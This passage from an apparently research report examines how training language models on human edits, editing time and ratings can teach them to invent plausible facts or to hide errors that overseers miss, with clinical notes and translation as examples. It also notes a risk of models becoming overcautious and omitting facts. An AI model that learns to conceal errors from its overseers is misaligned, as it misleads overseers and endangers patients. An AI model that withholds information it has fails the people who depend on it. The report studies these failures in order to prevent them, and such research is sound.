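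A doctor who finds one made-up dose might also check the other doses in the note. If there are five others and each takes 20 seconds, checking them adds 100 seconds, just above the 93 needed to make leaving a blank the better choice. But if only half of doctors did this, the average would be 50 seconds, and inventing a dose would still be the better choice. To capture this effect, a developer would also have to reward low editing time rather than low edit distance.

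Editing can also be more lenient than rating. A rater who spots a dangerous dose may reject the whole draft, while an overseer may fix the dose in ten seconds and approve the rest. Unlike the rating, the editing effort then reflects only how long the error took to fix, not how serious it was. Overseers may also edit a draft without correcting its errors, as some physicians did with faulty replies in Biro and colleagues' study.

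Editing times vary for many reasons, but a modest number of drafts could still reveal the 28 seconds that an invented dose saves over a blank. If times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about 37 drafts of each kind would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. A widely used product would collect that many quickly, although the model would still have to link the saving to the dose and not to something else in the draft.

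The size of the effect also depends on what else the developer rewards. Few developers would train on editing effort alone, and a separate reward for accuracy could outweigh the 28 seconds. OpenAI's experience suggests that the balance between rewards can shift unintentionally.

### A direct experiment

To test the inference, researchers could start with visit records whose facts they know and delete some facts from the version the model receives. Overseers would be able to look up the missing facts, at a realistic cost in time. The researchers would then train copies of the same model in three ways and keep a fourth copy as it was:

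- on low editing time, from overseers who edit and approve each draft
- on quick ratings of the same drafts, from people who know they won't edit them
- on accuracy, scored against the complete records, with a marked blank counting as better than an invention

Training would have to run for several rounds, with people reviewing new drafts in each, because a model can be rewarded for a trick only after trying it. Overseers who had not taken part in the training would then edit drafts from all four copies without knowing which copy wrote each draft.

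The researchers would need to count wrong statements, marked blanks and silent omissions separately for facts that were in the model's input and facts that were not. If rewarding low editing effort leads a model to invent facts, the copy trained on editing time should do well on the facts it received and fill in more of the missing ones with plausible errors. If hidden errors reduce the reward under editing, that copy should invent less than the copy trained on quick ratings and behave more like the copy trained on accuracy.

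Editing time would fall whether the model made fewer errors or learned to hide them, so the researchers would also have to measure the share of wrong statements that the new overseers catch. If the model makes fewer errors and overseers still catch the same share, it has improved. If it makes as many errors as before and overseers catch fewer of them, it has learned to hide them.

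## What does a model learn from the edits themselves?

Editing effort reduces an overseer's work to a single number, while the draft and the approved text together show which words the overseer replaced and what they wrote instead. Developers can train a model on these texts directly, but the model can then learn to repeat errors that the overseer missed. It can also learn to invent details, because overseers add true facts that the model had no way of knowing.

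### The preference built into an edit

Berger and colleagues call post-edits preferences by construction because the editor intends the new text to be better than the draft. The new text can still be less accurate, as some of the edited diagnoses in Google's study of g-AMIE were.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on Tower-Base, a language model for translation, using 7,000 German post-edits of Wikipedia text and 9,290 Russian post-edits of Microsoft software text. Editors had left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged, but only 6.4% of the German ones. The scores below come from XCOMET-XL, a program that estimates translation quality on a scale up to 100.

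| | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine drafts | 92.78 | 93.07 |
| Human post-edits | 95.55 | 95.29 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on post-edits | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| After fine-tuning, then preference training | 95.91 | 95.85 |

Fine-tuning brought the model level with the human editors, and preference training added 0.28 points in German and 0.56 in Russian. Both gains were statistically significant, but no person rated the translations. The large jump in Russian is partly an artefact, because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text.

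Fine-tuning on the post-edits also made the faulty drafts more probable, although the fine-tuning data did not include them. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than that of the post-edits. An edited text shares most of its words with its draft, so a model that learns one partly learns the other. Preference training then widened the gap between post-edits and drafts. Among the Russian test pairs in which editors had changed the draft, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft in 59.5% before training, 57.2% after fine-tuning and 68.4% after both fine-tuning and preference training.

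### What training does with a missed error

DPO adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(E) / π₀(E)) − log(π(D) / π₀(D)) ] )

E is the edited text and D is the draft. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it, and β is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls when training makes E more probable relative to D.

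A language model computes the probability of a text word by word, so log π(E) is the sum of each word's log probability given the words before it. Suppose a draft says "Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily. Pain in left knee," but the patient takes 10 mg and the pain is in the right knee. The overseer corrects the knee but misses the dose.

The wrong "20" now appears in both texts, after the same words. If training raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, it would add log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, to both the term for E and the term for D, so the difference between them would not change. DPO therefore does not train the model to be more or less confident in the wrong dose.

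If the note mentions the knee first, the cancellation is only approximate, because the "20" follows "right knee" in one text and "left knee" in the other. Which knee it is has little effect on the likely dose, so the two terms should stay close. They could differ more if the overseer had corrected a diagnosis, since a diagnosis affects which drugs and doses are likely to follow.

What remains after the cancellation doesn't target the error. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ by one word in the middle and concludes that a step of DPO will probably make both texts less likely overall. *GAW-PO* (2026) also notes that the preferred text can lose probability, especially when the texts differ in only a few words. An edit that corrects a dose might therefore make both the wrong dose and the correct drug name beside it slightly less likely.

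A model may get only a weak signal even from the errors that an overseer does correct. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied structured records whose right and wrong versions differ by only a few labels. They argue that DPO spreads its effect over unimportant formatting and can make some of the correct labels less probable. Lightly edited notes also differ from their drafts in only a few places, though they are prose rather than structured records.

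Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected text to cancel anything. Its loss is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the words in the approved text:

loss = −Σ log π(word | input and earlier words)

The wrong "20" is one of those words, so training makes it more probable, just as it does the corrected "right". Berger and colleagues also kept the drafts that editors had approved unchanged, so the model also learned to write any errors in the 56.7% of Russian translations that were unedited. Their best results came from recipes that included supervised fine-tuning, which also reinforces missed errors.

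#### Many overseers and the same kind of error

One overseer may correct an error that another misses. Suppose 100 drafts contain the same kind of wrong dose and overseers correct 30 of them. DPO then gets 30 pairs in which the right dose is preferred to the wrong one, and almost no signal from the other 70 drafts. Supervised fine-tuning gets 30 examples with the right dose and 70 with the wrong one. DPO can therefore learn the correction from a careful minority of overseers, while supervised fine-tuning would favor the wrong dose because it appears more often.

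Supervised fine-tuning could still make the model more accurate, because 70 errors are fewer than 100. If the model learned to make errors exactly as often as they appear in the approved notes, its error rate would fall with every round of editing and training.

But the remaining errors would be harder to find. As a made-up example, suppose each draft initially contains one obvious error, which overseers catch 90% of the time, and one subtle error, which they catch 10% of the time.

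| | Errors per draft | Share that overseers notice | Errors per approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| After one round | 1.00 | 18% | 0.82 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 11% | 0.73 |

The model improves, but nearly all its remaining errors are subtle. Training on low editing effort can reward a model for making new errors that are hard to notice, whereas here the subtle errors were present from the start and the editing removed the others. In both cases, an overseer would see drafts that need fewer and fewer corrections but still contain errors.

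### True additions that teach a model to invent

Careful overseers can also teach a model to write unsupported text. In the earlier example of a visit note with a marked blank for a missing dose, the overseer fills in the blank from a pharmacy list, and the approved note is correct. But the training example pairs that note with a record that contains no dose. Because the model never sees the pharmacy list, it can't learn to check it and can only learn to write a dose that the record doesn't support.

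Jeong and colleagues call such a change an ungrounded edit, meaning it adds or alters content that the model's input doesn't support. The content may well be true, since a doctor might have examined the patient without describing the findings aloud, or received a test result after the visit.

DPO does not prevent this. It would teach the model to prefer including the dose to leaving it blank, because the added dose appears only in the edited text. An error the rater missed appears in both texts, so its effect mostly cancels.

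#### How common these edits are

Jeong and colleagues examined the doctor's assessment and treatment plan in notes from 30,000 real encounters. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. The notes came from institutions across the United States between 2023 and 2026 and covered more than 50 specialties.

The researchers used a language model to label each edit, and it flagged 57% of the notes as containing ungrounded edits. One researcher then reviewed a random sample of 20 encounters and judged 80% to be true cases, which gives an estimate of 45.6% of notes (0.57 × 0.80). With only 20 encounters reviewed, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 32% to 54%. The true share could also be higher because the calculation omits ungrounded edits that the language model missed.

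Their labels answer three questions about each edit:

| Question | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change the clinical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin"; turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| If it is clinical, does the model's input support it? | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis from earlier notes; adding a test result the model never received |
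| Would most clinicians make it? | Global or personal | Correcting a central diagnosis; using a favourite abbreviation |

Clinical edits come in five kinds: correcting a fact, filling an omission, removing unneeded detail, making a statement more specific and changing how certain it sounds.

#### Training on the raw edits

For their training experiments, Jeong and colleagues built partly synthetic edits from MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records. Three small models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) drafted the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft in the clinician's place, first to match the content of the summary that a real clinician had written for that stay, and then to match its style. Eleven nurse practitioners helped check a sample of 25 edits, and a majority judged each one reasonable.

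The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its edited summaries. All three models' summaries became closer to what clinicians write but also included more statements that the patient's record didn't support. The table compares training on all edits with training after a filter had undone the unsupported ones.

| | Overlap with the clinician's summary (0 to 1) | Accuracy against the record (1 to 5) |
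|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 0.229 | 2.32 |
| Gemma, all edits | 0.359 | 2.14 |
| Gemma, ungrounded edits undone | 0.355 | 3.16 |
| Qwen, before training | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, all edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Qwen, ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 3.32 |

When Llama trained on all edits, its overlap rose from 0.290 to 0.363, but its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. The share of claims in Qwen's summaries that the record supports fell from 90% to 75%, while the summaries' average length grew from 109 words to 280.

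A developer who only compared the models' summaries with the clinicians' would have judged all three a success. Jeong and colleagues removed unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries before measuring the overlap, but the score still didn't reveal a problem.

#### Undoing the ungrounded edits

To filter the data, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare each edit with the patient's record, and they reversed any edit the record didn't support. Filtering kept nearly all the gain in overlap and most or all of the accuracy. The share of supported claims in Qwen's summaries recovered to 88%.

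The benefit grew steadily as they undid more of the ungrounded edits:

| Ungrounded edits undone | Claims supported by the record | Overlap with the clinician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.380 |
| 30% | 78% | 0.382 |
| 50% | 81% | 0.372 |
| 75% | 83% | 0.376 |
| All | 88% | 0.371 |

This is good evidence that the ungrounded edits caused most of the damage, since overlap barely changed while support for the claims rose at every step. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten hospital stays reached a similar result. They judged the model trained on all edits less faithful to the record than the untrained model in eight stays, while the model trained with the filter was at least as faithful as the untrained model in nine.

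Undoing personal edits as well further improved faithfulness for Qwen and Llama on the automatic measures but lost some of the overlap. The nurse practitioners found the resulting summaries less faithful than the untrained model's in four of the ten stays. The labels for personal edits were poor, matching the experts' labels in only 13 of 25 cases, compared with 75% to 80% for grounded and ungrounded edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the labelling and filtering instead of GPT-5.5, the filter still helped, but Qwen's share of supported claims recovered only to 84%.

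The size of the damage may not carry over to real products. The simulated clinician edited heavily, making around 25 edits per summary and expanding Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. Most real overseers change far less. Some details may also have looked unsupported only because MIMIC-III lacks the relevant notes. Training on the clinicians' original summaries, which were written without machine drafts, also made all three models less faithful to the record, so the problem is not unique to editing.

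#### What the filter leaves in

The filter checks only the edits, so it can't find errors the overseer didn't correct. A wrong dose that the overseer missed would end up in the filtered training text. The experiment also provides little evidence about such errors, because the simulated clinician had the real summary and replaced whatever conflicted with it.

The filter can put an error back into the draft. Suppose a doctor remembers that the patient's dose changed last week and corrects the draft, but the record still shows the old dose. Because the record doesn't support the correction, the filter would restore the old dose. That may still be the better training example, since the model could only have known what the record said, but it teaches the model to follow its input even when the input is wrong.

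The two routes to wrong text therefore need different remedies:

| | Errors the overseer missed | True facts the model couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approved text correct? | No | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the error more probable | Teaches the model to supply such facts |
| DPO | Little or no signal | Teaches the model to prefer supplying them |
| Effect of a more careful overseer | Fewer errors in the training data | Possibly more such additions |
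| Effect of the filter | None | Removes most of them |

A preference for complete drafts matters for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO because it gives overseers a reason to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Each filled gap can become an example of writing something the input doesn't contain. The experimental evidence here covers only supervised fine-tuning, because Jeong and colleagues didn't train with DPO.

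### Overseers who fix only some faults

Overseers often stop editing before the text is as good as it could be. Misra and colleagues tested how this affects different kinds of training. A language model acted as the editor, with a hidden list of preferences such as bullet points or brevity. A thorough editor applied the whole list to every draft, while a partial one applied only some items each time. The researchers trained models on each editor's work, then measured how much the thorough editor would change in the models' new drafts. The figures below give the edit distance divided by draft length for summaries, so lower is better.

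| Training | Edits from the thorough editor | Edits from the partial editor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked well with thorough edits but hardly helped with partial ones, because it trains the model to copy the edited text, including any problems the editor didn't fix. DPO worked better with partial edits, since it only requires the edited version to be better than the original. With thorough edits, though, DPO did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output.

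In the email task, DPO scored 0.34 with either editor, while supervised fine-tuning scored 0.42 and 0.45 (lower is better). Combining the two methods was no better than DPO alone with thorough edits and clearly worse with partial ones (0.49), so no method was best in every setting. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping several trained models and choosing among them during use, based on whose drafts needed the least editing. This had the best worst-case result, but it again uses editing effort to measure quality.

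Their theory explains the weakness of supervised fine-tuning. The guarantee for supervised fine-tuning includes an error that more data doesn't remove, and this error is larger when editors are unlikely to turn a draft into the best possible text. The guarantee for DPO has no such error, but it assumes that people edit a worse text into a better one more often than the reverse, where "better" means closer to the text that needs the least editing.

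The partial editor is only a rough model of an overseer who misses errors, partly because the faults were matters of style. The editor also skipped preferences at random, so it corrected every fault in some examples. Real overseers probably miss the same subtle errors repeatedly, which would leave DPO with few corrections of those errors to learn from.

### Edits of an older model's drafts

Companies replace their models faster than they can collect new edits. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where the available post-edits correct the output of older translation systems. The current model's translations are better than those edited texts in most respects, but the edits still contain useful information about style.

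Editors tend to stay close to the draft they are given. Among about 24,000 English–Hindi examples, 55.3% of the post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation, and 23.7% were closer to the new translation. If an editor missed an error in the old draft, supervised fine-tuning on the post-edit could teach that error to a newer model that no longer makes it.

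Ordinary DPO barely changed the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks (−0.4 percentage points), so Dhaipule and colleagues designed a method that avoids imitating either old text. It tends to lower the probability of both texts, the draft's more than the other's, and it penalises the model for making its own earlier translation less likely. Another term limits how far the model's predictions can shift at each word.

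| Change in pass rate, English–Hindi (percentage points) | Language model as judge | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| All seven checks | +14.9 | +13.8 |
| Style | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| Fluency | +16.5 | +37.3 |
| Accuracy | −5.4 | −3.5 |

The translations became more fluent but less accurate, a combination that makes errors harder to spot. This was partly because the researchers had selected edits that improved style and punctuation. The translators traced most of the lost accuracy to minor untranslated passages, while mistranslations hardly changed. In English–Turkish, where the researchers used all the edits, accuracy rose by 1.0 point. So learning from edits doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a developer who selects edits for style should check accuracy separately. The share of translations passing every check rose by 14.9 points even though accuracy fell, so that measure alone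 would have hidden the loss.

### Are edits better evidence of accuracy than comparisons?

An edit shows where an error was and what should replace it, whereas a comparison yields one verdict on two whole texts, each of which may contain errors. For example, a rater might have to weigh a wrong drug dose in one text against three omissions in the other, while an editor could fix all four.

Berger and colleagues add that comparisons of translations are less reliable than ratings, citing *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018). That study gives the claim limited support. Raters agreed about as much on comparisons (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24) as on five-point ratings (0.23). Adjusting for how each person used the scale raised agreement on ratings to 0.28, which was not significantly better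 than agreement on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to edit translations, so their figures can't show that edits are more reliable than either.

Raters who compared two translations commented that it was hard to choose when the two were similar or similarly bad. Those who gave ratings struggled with long sentences that had only a few errors, but serious ones. An editor doesn't have to score such a sentence, but still has to notice the errors.

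The cancellation in DPO gives edits another advantage. If a rater chooses the fuller of two independent drafts without noticing that its dose is wrong, and the other draft has the right dose, training will favour the wrong dose. If an overseer misses the same error while editing, it remains in both the original and the edited text and gets little reinforcement. A developer who uses DPO therefore risks less from missed errors with edits than with comparisons, but adding supervised fine-tuning removes this advantage.

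Comparisons have their own advantage, because a rater who sees two drafts with different doses knows that one must be wrong, and would get no such warning from a single draft. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that seeing two translations gives raters more cues. People in their study repeated their own comparisons more consistently than their own ratings (0.51 against 0.40), although the difference could be due to chance.

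None of these studies trained one model on edits and another on comparisons of the same drafts, then counted each model's wrong statements. The available evidence suggests that an edit gives better information than a comparison does about the words the overseer changed, provided that the model's input supports the change. An edit gives very little information about the words the overseer left alone, and in Biro and colleagues' study of replies to patients, participants left most of the planted errors in place.

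## How could rater instructions counteract the effect?

Instructions are easy to change. They could weaken the first two steps of the chain by changing which drafts people favour and how many wrong statements they find. But many editors already work under instructions, and some of these encourage them to leave a draft alone.

### Rules for post-editors

TAUS, a translation industry association, published the industry's first public post-editing guidelines in 2010. *A Comparative Study of Post-editing Guidelines* (Hu and Cadwell, 2016) compares a later version with four other sets. Such guidelines distinguish light post-editing, which makes a text usable, from full post-editing, which aims for quality closer to human translation. For light post-editing, TAUS asks editors to use as much of the raw machine output as possible. One set for student translators includes the same instruction for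 full post-editing.

Under all these guidelines, the translation should keep the meaning of the source, but two of them also instruct light post-editors to spend little or no time researching terminology. An editor who doesn't look up an unfamiliar drug name may not realise that it is wrong, and so may leave an error that changes the meaning.

O'Brien (2009) gives a stricter example, a brief for full post-editing. Editors had to make all necessary corrections, but when two options were correct, they had to choose the one that needed fewer edits. If they couldn't think of an improvement straight away, they had to leave the output unchanged. An editor who suspected a fault but had no ready fix would let it pass, and the edit log would record the passage as acceptable.

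ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, has a similar rule. It calls for using as much machine output as possible in both full and light post-editing, according to *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines* (Rico Pérez, 2024). The standard also lists checking accuracy and correcting errors among the purposes of post-editing (ISO, 2017).

The rule to keep the machine's text is sensible because translators find it hard to separate essential changes from matters of taste. In *How to work with light post-editing*, the translation company Semantix expects the work to go about twice as fast as ordinary translation, which leaves little time for rewriting correct sentences. But the rule becomes a problem when a developer trains on the results, because a short edit distance then partly reflects the rule itself.

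Minimal editing causes less trouble when editors have a correct text to compare with, though overseers seldom do. NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines for a translation programme called BOLT. Under these guidelines, a machine translation's score is the smallest number of edits needed to make it as meaningful and understandable as a reference translation. Professionals wrote the reference, and others checked it in three rounds.

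ISO 18587 is under revision, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), released a draft for public comment until 11 November 2026. The draft's new title refers to "non-human translation output". In *ISO 18587* (2025), Crossley expected the revision to cover customers' requirements and risk assessment in more detail, and to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. A risk assessment could justify checking a medicine leaflet more closely than a product description.

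Some editing guidelines already require fact-checking. In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced editors improve AI responses for a data set used to test detectors of machine-written text. The editors had to check facts where necessary and link any sources they had searched for. One editor, for example, corrected a model's list of the colours of the electronic game Simon by changing orange to yellow. Editors had to discard any response that needed substantial factual changes, which keeps half-corrected texts out of the data, although a doctor who discards a draft still has to write the note.

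### Truthfulness and helpfulness in rater guidelines

Some developers tell raters how to rank accuracy against other qualities. An early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the data the model learned from, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

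Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, raters were to prefer a less truthful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not for a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. The exception doesn't cover the two visit notes because they are medical, so a rater who noticed the three wrong statements in A should choose B, which has three gaps. For an invitation to an office party, the same rater could reasonably choose a fuller draft with a small mistake.

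Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked copy of Apple's January 2025 instructions for rating a digital assistant. According to the article, raters should always rank truthful and safe answers above misleading or harmful ones, even if the latter are better written. Raters score truthfulness separately, and an answer that isn't fully truthful can't receive the top score for satisfaction. But satisfaction also includes comprehensiveness, including "nice-to-have extras", and the article adds that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one.

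Apple's definition of truthfulness would also help with ungrounded edits. Under this definition, an answer that adds information from outside the user's reference text is untruthful, even when the information is correct. A rater who applied it to approved visit notes would flag the true facts that doctors add from memory.

Other projects leave the ranking to the rater. The instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study, emphasised overall preference. That suits a study of personal taste, but it leaves raters free to put completeness ahead of accuracy.

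The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave and is not a guide for raters. It ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, leaving something out is better than getting it wrong, even with a caveat. In one example, when a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen violates the spec, and so does replying only "I can't answer that."

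Under the spec, models should also omit inessential details they are unsure of. That is reasonable in a chat, but in a draft it leaves an unmarked gap that the overseer may miss.

### Six candidate instructions

| Instruction | What it should change | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the draft as if it would be sent unedited | Raters stop discounting faults they plan to fix | Raters who will edit the draft still know it |
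| Put accuracy before completeness | An error counts for more than a gap | Raters can't penalise errors they miss |
| Score wrong statements and gaps separately | Completeness no longer hides errors in a single score | Developers may still combine the scores badly |
| Do not penalise a clearly marked blank | Inventing a missing fact no longer pays | Models may leave out facts they have |
| Check named facts against the source before choosing | Raters find more errors | Checking takes time, and the source may be wrong |
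| Ignore the editing effort | Drafts that are quick to finish lose their advantage | Raters may not realise that effort influences them |

Raters who imagine sending a draft unedited need to know who would read it. InstructGPT's and Apple's guidelines both suggest that raters ask which answer they would rather receive. In a chat, the person who receives the answer also uses it, but a doctor who receives a draft has to edit it for the patient, so the same question may lead raters to choose the draft that saves the doctor work. It would be better to ask raters which draft would be safer for the patient.

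Taken literally, though, this instruction conflicts with the one about marked blanks. It penalises drafts that honestly leave a blank, because nobody would send a patient a message with the dose missing. Raters could instead judge each draft as if someone had filled in the marked blanks correctly and changed nothing else.

If raters were told never to penalize blanks, a model could avoid every penalty by leaving everything blank. The instructions should exempt a blank only when the fact is missing from the model's input. If the dose is in the record, raters should penalize a blank as they would any other omission. This instruction works only if raters check the record to see whether the fact is there.

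Putting accuracy first can go wrong when an omission is more dangerous than an error. One of the faulty replies in Biro and colleagues' study missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. A rater who always treated errors as worse than omissions might prefer that reply to one that gave the right warning but the wrong clinic address. The ranking therefore needs an exception for omissions that could cause serious harm.

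Separate scores are feasible, since the GPs in Moramarco and colleagues' study counted faults separately. With separate scores, a developer who later decides that errors matter more can change the weights without collecting new ratings.

### Why a heavier weight is not enough

Suppose raters follow an accuracy-first instruction by deducting 3 points for each wrong statement they notice and 1 point for each gap. They notice all three gaps in draft B, so B loses 3 points. If they notice half of the wrong statements in draft A, A loses 4.5 points on average (3 × 0.5 × 3) and B scores higher. If they notice only a fifth, A loses 1.8 points on average and again scores higher, despite the instruction.

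With these weights, raters have to notice more than a third of the wrong statements for B to score higher. Even the highest detection rate possible in Biro and colleagues' study, 35%, would barely be enough.

Weighting errors more heavily lowers A's average score, but a rater who notices none of its errors still deducts nothing. At 10 points per error, A would lose 6 points on average even if raters noticed each of its three errors only a fifth of the time. If raters notice each error independently with probability d, the chance of missing all three is (1 − d)³.

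| Detection rate (d) | Average points A loses, at 3 per error | Points B loses | Raters who notice no error in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | 3 | 13% |
| 35% | 3.15 | 3 | 27% |
| 20% | 1.80 | 3 | 51% |
| 8% | 0.69 | 3 | 79% |

The last row uses the rate at which editors corrected the wrong angle in the origami lesson, which was one in 13. The raters in the final column would choose A even if they followed the instruction perfectly.

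Asking raters to check named facts raises d. Suppose one of A's three errors is a wrong drug dose, which raters always catch when they compare the dose with the record. If they still notice only a fifth of the other errors, A loses 4.2 points on average (3 + 2 × 0.2 × 3). Every rater deducts at least 3 points from A, so A can at best tie with B.

Exempting marked blanks also helps, because B then loses nothing if its three gaps are marked blanks for facts the model never had. A rater who notices a single error in A prefers B, and a rater who notices none sees a tie. Some raters would probably break the tie in favour of the fuller draft, but a tie is still better than a clear preference for the draft with errors.

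### Do people follow such instructions?

Examples in instructions can strongly influence the people who read them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-task data sets whose items crowdworkers had written after seeing samples. On average, 72.7% of the samples for a data set shared one simple pattern of words, and 60.5% of the items workers wrote had the same pattern. In one data set, 36% of the samples asked for a name with wording such as "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions.

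To test whether the pattern was common simply because it suited the task, Parmar and colleagues also collected items for two of the data sets without showing samples. The pattern then became substantially less frequent. It also affected models trained only on items that had it. Smaller models scored 55.9 on average on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it, while larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0.

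These workers were writing items, and rating drafts may be different. But the results are a reason to vary the examples in rater instructions. If every example of an error is a wrong dose, raters may check doses carefully and overlook a wrong diagnosis.

Instructions about effort seem to have less influence. Artemova and colleagues recommended that editors change 20% to 40% of each response, but the editors changed 70% on average. Some reported that rewriting whole sections could be more effective than editing parts of them. A program calculated the 70% figure, and the editors may have judged the share differently. Still, if editors disregard a request to change less, a request to ignore effort may not work either.

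A small result from grammar correction suggests what raters might choose if they ignored effort. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four judges compared pairs of corrected texts without having to do any rewriting themselves. When only one correction in a pair was a rewrite and the judges reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of pairs (about ten of 12).

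Editors may also understand the same instruction differently. Rico Pérez describes two studies, with three and five student translators, in which participants interpreted post-editing guidelines differently. One difficulty was deciding which edits were necessary. Raters told to "put accuracy first" may similarly disagree about whether a rounded figure or a missing qualification makes a statement wrong.

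Warnings may not help much either. They had no reliable effect in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Introductory screens made people accept Kocielnik and colleagues' email assistant more readily, but people may have tolerated more errors rather than found more.

None of these studies compares raters who had an accuracy-first instruction with raters who judged the same drafts without one. InstructGPT's two rankings don't provide that comparison either, because raters used one for training data and the other for the final evaluation. It is therefore uncertain how much such an instruction changes raters' preferences between complete and accurate drafts.

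### What accuracy-first rating would cost

Checking facts slows raters down. If a draft takes one minute to read and contains six named facts that each take 20 seconds to check, rating it takes three minutes, so a rater gets through 20 drafts an hour instead of 60 without checking.

Collecting more quick ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong preference. With 3 points per error and a detection rate of 20%, A would win with 51% of raters, tie with 38% and lose with 10%. It would be better to have raters check only the facts that could cause harm if wrong, such as doses and the side of the body.

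Agreement between raters may fall too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on strong preferences because its raters were already so inconsistent about slight ones. Suppose raters choose B whenever they notice an error in A, and otherwise choose A. If each rater notices the error 20% of the time, two raters would agree only half of the time. Raters who always picked the fuller draft would agree every time, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would keep the worse instruction.

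Filtering by agreement has the same weakness. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* kept pairs on which three AI judges agreed and discarded those on which they split two to one. Where human judges reached a consensus, it matched the AI majority in 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones, so the filter did remove unreliable labels. But when an error is hard to see, the dissenting judge may be the only one who noticed it. Three accuracy-first raters with a detection rate of 20% would split two to one over A and B in 75% of cases. If raters had to quote each error they found, the developer could check the quotations rather than count votes.

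Models may also become too cautious. The InstructGPT researchers feared that a model trained to refuse some requests for the sake of truthfulness and harmlessness would also refuse harmless ones, and OpenAI's Model Spec counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation. Models that write drafts could become too cautious in a similar way if raters overlook gaps. If raters notice only a tenth of the gaps in B, it loses 0.3 points on average, and A loses more than that if raters notice over 3% of its errors. A model trained on such ratings could learn to leave out anything it might get wrong. Developers could detect this by counting how often a draft omits facts that were in the model's input.

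### A sample instruction

The wording below is an untested proposal for raters comparing two drafts of a document, such as a visit note, with its source. It is short because long instructions can be hard to follow. In a study that Rico Pérez cites, some translators disliked post-editing partly because the instructions were too cumbersome.

Instructions could tell raters to check every name, number, date, dose and side of the body in both drafts against the source before choosing. Raters would quote each statement that is wrong or that the source does not support, and list separately what each draft leaves out. A marked blank would count as a gap only if the source contains the missing fact. Raters would then imagine that someone fills in the marked blanks correctly and sends the draft with no other changes, and they would choose the draft with fewer faults that could seriously harm the reader,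 whether those are wrong statements or gaps. If the drafts are equal on that point, raters would choose the one with fewer wrong statements, and compare the remaining gaps only if the drafts are still equal. They would ignore how long either draft would take them to edit, and note anything they could not check.

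## What can be changed besides the instructions?

Telling raters to put accuracy first doesn't help with errors they don't notice. Developers and employers can also change what raters see while editing, how they are paid, and which records go into training. The table lists the main measures in the order they take effect.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | Tested on a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
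| Overseer writes first | Detection, mainly of gaps | Most of the time the draft saves | No |
| Source links | Detection | Time to open and read them | No |
| Marked doubtful passages | Detection, possibly at the expense of unmarked text | Wrong or missing marks | No |
| Forced checks | Detection | Time and annoyance | No |
| Planted errors | Measure detection | Preparation, and the risk that one gets out | No |
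| Pay for vigilance | Effort, and so detection | Bonuses | No |
| Independent raters | Weight given to errors | A second reader | Not against overseers' ratings |
| Audits of approved text | Remove bad data | Expert time | Only indirectly |
| Hindsight feedback | Weight given to errors | Waiting for outcomes or simulating them | Yes, for shopping and similar advice |
| Edit discovery | Which outputs get a careful check | Errors in outputs it skips | No |

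### Writing first

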